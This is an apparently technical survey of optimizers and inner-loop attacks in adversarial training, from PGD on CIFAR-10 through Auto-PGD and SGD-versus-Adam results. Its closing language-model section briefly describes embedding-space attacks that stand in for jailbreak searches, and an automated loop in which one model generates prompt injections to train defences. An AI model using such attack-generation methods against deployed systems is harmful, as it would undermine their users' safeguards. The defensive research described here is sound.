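The attack in lines 1 to 4 is called projected gradient descent (PGD), although it increases the loss. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps with h = 2.

Suppose three pixels have perturbations of 7, −1 and 3, and gradients of 0.02, −0.0001 and −0.5. One inner step of size 2 changes the perturbations to 9, −3 and 1, and the first is then clipped to the limit of 8. The second pixel moves as far as the third, although its gradient is 5,000 times smaller. Sign steps make h easy to choose because the distance each pixel has to cover is known in advance. Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel up to 14 units, enough to reach a given limit from seven-eighths of its possible starting points.

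On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, a network trained on clean images fell from 99.2% accuracy to 6.4% after a single sign step of 0.3. With adversarial training, a network of the same design was 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack Mądry and colleagues tried. On CIFAR-10, which was harder, their adversarially trained network scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% against a 20-step attack.

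### A max player without a history

The sign step is Adam with β = ρ = 0 and a negligible ε. Because of bias correction, it is also Adam's first step for any β and ρ. A GAN's discriminator keeps momentum and denominators from thousands of earlier steps, but a perturbation has no history beyond its own minibatch. When the same image comes up in the next epoch, its perturbation starts from a new random point.

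The weights' optimizer is therefore solving something close to an ordinary minimization problem. In the game f = xy, for example, if y is limited to values between −1 and 1 and the max player solves its problem before every step in x, then y is always the sign of x, and f becomes |x|. Gradient descent on |x| moves x toward zero by h per step, without rotation, until x is within h of the solution.

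The players cycle again if the min player also jumps straight to its best response. With x also limited to values between −1 and 1, they go from (1, 1) to (−1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and back to (1, 1). *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proves that alternating best responses can also fail to converge with a linear classifier, even in a game with a unique equilibrium, which is robust. So the training loop needs small weight steps as well as a strong attack.

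### When the weight gradient can be trusted

Danskin's theorem justifies line 5 of the loop. Let Φ(x) be the maximum of f(x, y) over y. The theorem requires y to come from a closed and bounded set, and f to have an x-gradient that is continuous in both variables. In the general form that *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms* (2021) gives, the slope of Φ in a direction d is then

max over best responses y⋆ of ⟨d, ∇ₓf(x, y⋆)⟩

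If the best response y⋆ is unique, Φ is differentiable and its gradient is the x-gradient of f at y⋆. A weight step that uses the gradient at the worst perturbation is then a gradient step on the worst-case loss.

Even then, the worst-case loss can be harder to minimize than the ordinary one. *Group-Structured Adversarial Training* (2021) shows that when f is strongly concave in y, with condition number κ, the gradient of Φ can change up to 1 + κ times as fast as the gradient of f. The weights may therefore need steps smaller by the same factor.

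Mądry and colleagues also used a corollary that, when there are several best responses, stepping against the x-gradient at any one of them lowers Φ. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues (2023) showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* that this is false. For example, if f = x₁ + 2x₂y with y between −1 and 1, then Φ = x₁ + 2|x₂|, and every y is a best response at x = (0, 0). The gradient at y = 1 is (1, 2), and a step of 0.1 against it leads to (−0.1, −0.2), which raises Φ from 0 to 0.3. The gradient at y = 0 is (1, 0), and a step of the same size against it lowers Φ to −0.1.

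Near-ties of this kind may be common in networks. Mądry and colleagues attacked individual images from 100,000 random starts each. The final losses were almost equal, but the perturbations were far apart, typically at angles close to 90 degrees. They reasonably took the similar losses as a sign that gradient methods can solve the inner problem. But when distant perturbations have nearly equal losses, basing the weight step on only one of them is risky.

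The theorem also requires a true maximizer, which a few sign steps may not find. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that a good but suboptimal perturbation can produce a weight gradient of zero, which stops training at a point where the worst-case loss could still fall. It also gives a version of the theorem for networks whose loss has kinks, such as ReLU networks.

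In practice the loop works better than these objections suggest. Mądry and colleagues saw the loss on attacked training images fall steadily. Latorre and colleagues built a method on the correct reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10 it gained robustness faster than ordinary PGD training early on and was more stable. PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalization, and Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why.

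### Boundary maximizers and group weights

When each pixel's value can change by at most 8 in either direction, the region is small enough that the loss is often close to linear. The worst perturbation then has most pixels at their limits, where the gradient still points outward. Li and colleagues had to exclude this boundary case from their theory of TiAda.

For example, suppose y must stay between −1 and 1, its gradient stays at 1, and AdaGrad runs with h = 0.1. After y reaches its limit, every step still adds 1 to the sum under the square root. If the gradient switches to −1 after 10,000 steps, y needs about 2,100 steps to reach the other limit, compared with about 115 if AdaGrad is restarted at the switch.

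Standard adversarial training avoids this because no perturbation lasts long enough to build up a large sum. The robust-classification tests of NeAda and TiAda avoided it by penalizing large perturbations instead of limiting them.

In group-weighted robust optimization, neither escape is available. The training data fall into groups, such as patients from different hospitals, and the objective is

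f(x, y) = y₁L₁(x) + y₂L₂(x) + …

where Lₖ is the average loss on group k, and the weights yₖ are nonnegative and sum to 1. The max player puts more weight on the groups with the highest losses, and y carries over from one minibatch to the next. Its gradient is the list of group losses, which usually stay positive at the solution, so AdaGrad's sums would grow for the whole run.

Rotation also occurs here. Suppose two groups have losses 1 + x and 1 − x, for x near zero. Then f = 1 + (y₁ − y₂)x, which is the game xy plus a constant, with y₁ − y₂ as the max player's variable. A common update multiplies each yₖ by exp(hLₖ) and rescales the weights to sum to 1. The logarithm of y₁/y₂ then changes by 2hx per step, so it adds up past differences between the two losses. When x crosses zero, the group that had the higher loss still has the larger weight, so x overshoots. With infinitely small steps,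 the players circle the solution forever.

Putting all weight on the currently worst group would turn the objective into 1 + |x| and remove the rotation. But finding that group exactly requires computing every group's loss at every step, and a minibatch may contain only a few examples from a rare group. The max player's updates therefore usually have to carry information over from earlier steps, and choosing an optimizer for x raises the same questions as in a GAN.

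### Adapting the attack's step size

While the weights are fixed, a rising loss means the attack is making progress. Auto-PGD, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore adjusts its step size h using the loss and needs no gradient history. It starts with h = 2B, the full width of the allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves h if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if h stayed the same at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since. After halving h, it returns to the best perturbation so far.

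Auto-PGD also has momentum, but it comes from the last move, so a pixel that stays at its limit builds up none. Adam's first moment would keep averaging that pixel's outward gradients. Suppose a pixel's gradient points outward for the first five steps of a ten-step attack and then reverses without changing size. With β = 0.9, Adam would still push the pixel against its limit for three of the remaining five steps.

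Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six fixed-step versions of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist attacks. The table gives the networks' average accuracy under attack, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The fixed-step column shows PGD with momentum and h = B/4, the version that most often did best.

| Loss the attack maximizes | Fixed steps | Auto-PGD | Networks where Auto-PGD beat all six |
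|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.8% | 54.0% | 32 |
| Score margin | 50.4% | 49.5% | 37 |
| Rescaled score margin | 50.5% | 48.5% | 35 |

The adaptive step size gained one or two points, while replacing cross-entropy with the score margin (the gap between the scores of the best wrong class and the right one) gained more than four. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient can round to exactly zero. Sign steps and Adam cancel a gradient's scale, but they can't recover its direction once it has rounded to zero.

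These figures concern testing, and Croce and Hein's comparison doesn't address whether using Auto-PGD during training also produces more robust networks. Auto-PGD is now part of AutoAttack, their ensemble of four attacks, which has become a standard test.

### Cutting the inner loop to one step

An attack that takes a single sign step of size B requires the least computation, but training against it can fail completely. For large B, Mądry and colleagues found that networks learned to handle the few perturbations this attack produces and had no robustness to PGD. For example, suppose the loss is y − y², where the perturbation y ranges from −1 to 1 and y = 0 is the clean input. The gradient at y = 0 is positive, so the one-step attack jumps to y = 1, where the loss is 0, the same as on the clean input. Steps of 0.25 would have found the maximum loss of 0.25 at y = 0.5. Training can therefore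 make the one-step attack ineffective by changing the shape of the loss without lowering its maximum.

A random start makes one-step training workable, though weaker. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang et al., 2020) compares three ways of training WRN-34-10, a wide residual network, on CIFAR-10 with the same weight decay. Ten-step training gave 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack, and one-step training with a random start gave 44.1%. A third method, which repeats each minibatch four times and reuses gradient computations for both players, gave 45.7%. The last two methods ran for only 15 and 24 epochs, compared with 110 for ten-step training, so the weaker attack may not account for the whole difference.

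### SGD or Adam for the weights

Most work on robust image classifiers uses stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum 0.9, though we might expect Adam to do well if the weights face nearly ordinary minimization. Pang and colleagues compared optimizers on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and ten-step attacks. SGD started with a learning rate of 0.1, and Adam and AdamW with 0.0001. The table gives accuracy at each run's best checkpoint.

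| Weight optimizer | Clean images | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| Adam | 83.2% | 48.9% | 44.0% |
| AdamW | 81.7% | 46.6% | 42.4% |

Adam scored 4.5 points lower under AutoAttack but slightly higher on clean images, so it could fit the data. However, the comparison used one learning rate for each method, and weight decay could explain much of AdamW's deficit. At the experiments' default decay setting of 0.0005, SGD with momentum shrinks the weights by about 0.05% per step. AdamW multiplies the same setting by a much smaller learning rate, so it shrinks them about 10,000 times less. Pang and colleagues themselves found that raising the setting from 0.0001 to 0.0005 under SGD improved WRN-34-10 by 5.8 points, about as much as AdamW's deficit.

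*Generalist++* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that trains separate learners on clean and attacked images and combines them. Adam worked well for the clean-image learner, but switching an attacked-image learner from SGD to Adam clearly reduced robustness. Adam's initial learning rate was again 0.0001.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found less uniform results in a broader comparison, *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*. They trained five networks on CIFAR-10 with ten steps of Auto-PGD as the inner loop. The table shows accuracy under attack for the runs with a per-pixel limit of 8, first at the best checkpoint and then at the end of training. ViT stands for vision transformer.

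| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.8 / 41.7 | 39.6 / 38.6 | 43.9 / 43.7 |
| WRN-34-10 | 44.1 / 37.2 | 42.5 / 41.4 | 46.7 / 43.8 |
| WRN-34-20 | 41.1 / 39.2 | 42.6 / 40.9 | 46.6 / 46.8 |
| ViT-B | 31.0 / 26.2 | 12.1 / 12.9 | 30.4 / 19.9 |
| ViT-L | 34.3 / 25.6 | 12.9 / 6.1 | 31.8 / 23.0 |

AdamW did clearly worse than SGD on the smallest network but better on WRN-34-20. On the transformers, AdamW reached only 17% to 18% accuracy even on clean images, where guessing gives 10%. Those runs failed to train, so they provide little evidence about robustness. The SGD baseline also looks poorly tuned, since its results got worse as the convolutional networks grew, and Pang and colleagues' WRN-34-10 kept 52.2% accuracy under AutoAttack. On ImageNet, SGD did best, and Yan and colleagues say that Muon needs more tuning there.

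Adam might produce less robust weights partly because gradients are noisy in adversarial training. Dabouei, Taherkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Outer Optimization in Adversarial Training*, measured the weight gradients of a network on CIFAR-10. Going from clean training to adversarial training at B = 8 raised the average gradient length from 4.3 to 10.0 and the variance from 118 to 185. They didn't test Adam, but they tested other ways of controlling gradient length on a ResNet-18. Under AutoAttack, SGD with momentum had 46.8% accuracy. Dividing each minibatch gradient by its length raised this to 47.8%, and limiting the length of each example's gradient raised it to 49.2%. The last method also nearly eliminated the late drop in robustness that is common in adversarial training.

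So normalizing the overall step length helps here, as it did in GANs, and Adam's weakness probably has another cause, plausibly its separate scaling of each coordinate. *The best algorithm for adversarial training* argues that an optimizer should enlarge the margin between classes in the geometry of the allowed perturbations. For a linear classifier, changing every pixel by up to B can lower the score by B times the sum of the absolute weights. The weight vectors (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same length, but the score can drop by B with the first and by 2B with the second. Updates close to sign steps move all weights by similar amounts, which favours vectors like the second.

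If this were the main cause, AdamW should do relatively better when the attack limits the total change to the image, because the damage then depends on the largest weight. Yan and colleagues tested such attacks, with mixed results. At the best checkpoints of PreActResNet-18, AdamW's deficit shrinks from 6.2 points to 3.4. At the end of training on WRN-34-10, AdamW goes from 4.2 points ahead to 1.6 behind.

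### Language models

The inner problem is harder for text because words can't change by small amounts. Many methods therefore perturb the embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) describes the usual form, in which PGD on the embeddings replaces a compute-heavy search for jailbreak prompts, and the weights are trained to minimize the resulting loss plus a second loss that preserves the model's usefulness. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds a second maximization that gives more weight to the examples where the attack does the most damage.

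The weight optimizer is typically AdamW, the default for language models. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) used it to adversarially train the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on a billion tokens, with ten attack steps per weight step. The attack could perturb each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's length. All runs used AdamW with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, so the results don't show how another optimizer would have performed.

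*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) searches over actual text instead. It trains models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in documents or web pages. One language model proposes injections, a judge scores the results, and the scores guide the next round, for up to 240 attempts. This max player has no gradient or step size, so Adam can only be used to update the trained model's weights. Compared with an earlier defence trained on fixed, simple injections, training on these stronger attacks cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5 across three test attacks. Chen and colleagues also released the injections they found. Training on this fixed collection is ordinary minimization, with no max player, and it improved security too.

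No controlled comparison of SGD and AdamW for adversarially trained language models appears to have been published as of November 2026. AdamW is the default, but that isn't enough reason to assume it works better, since *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) found that plain SGD performed surprisingly well in another kind of language-model training, reinforcement learning.
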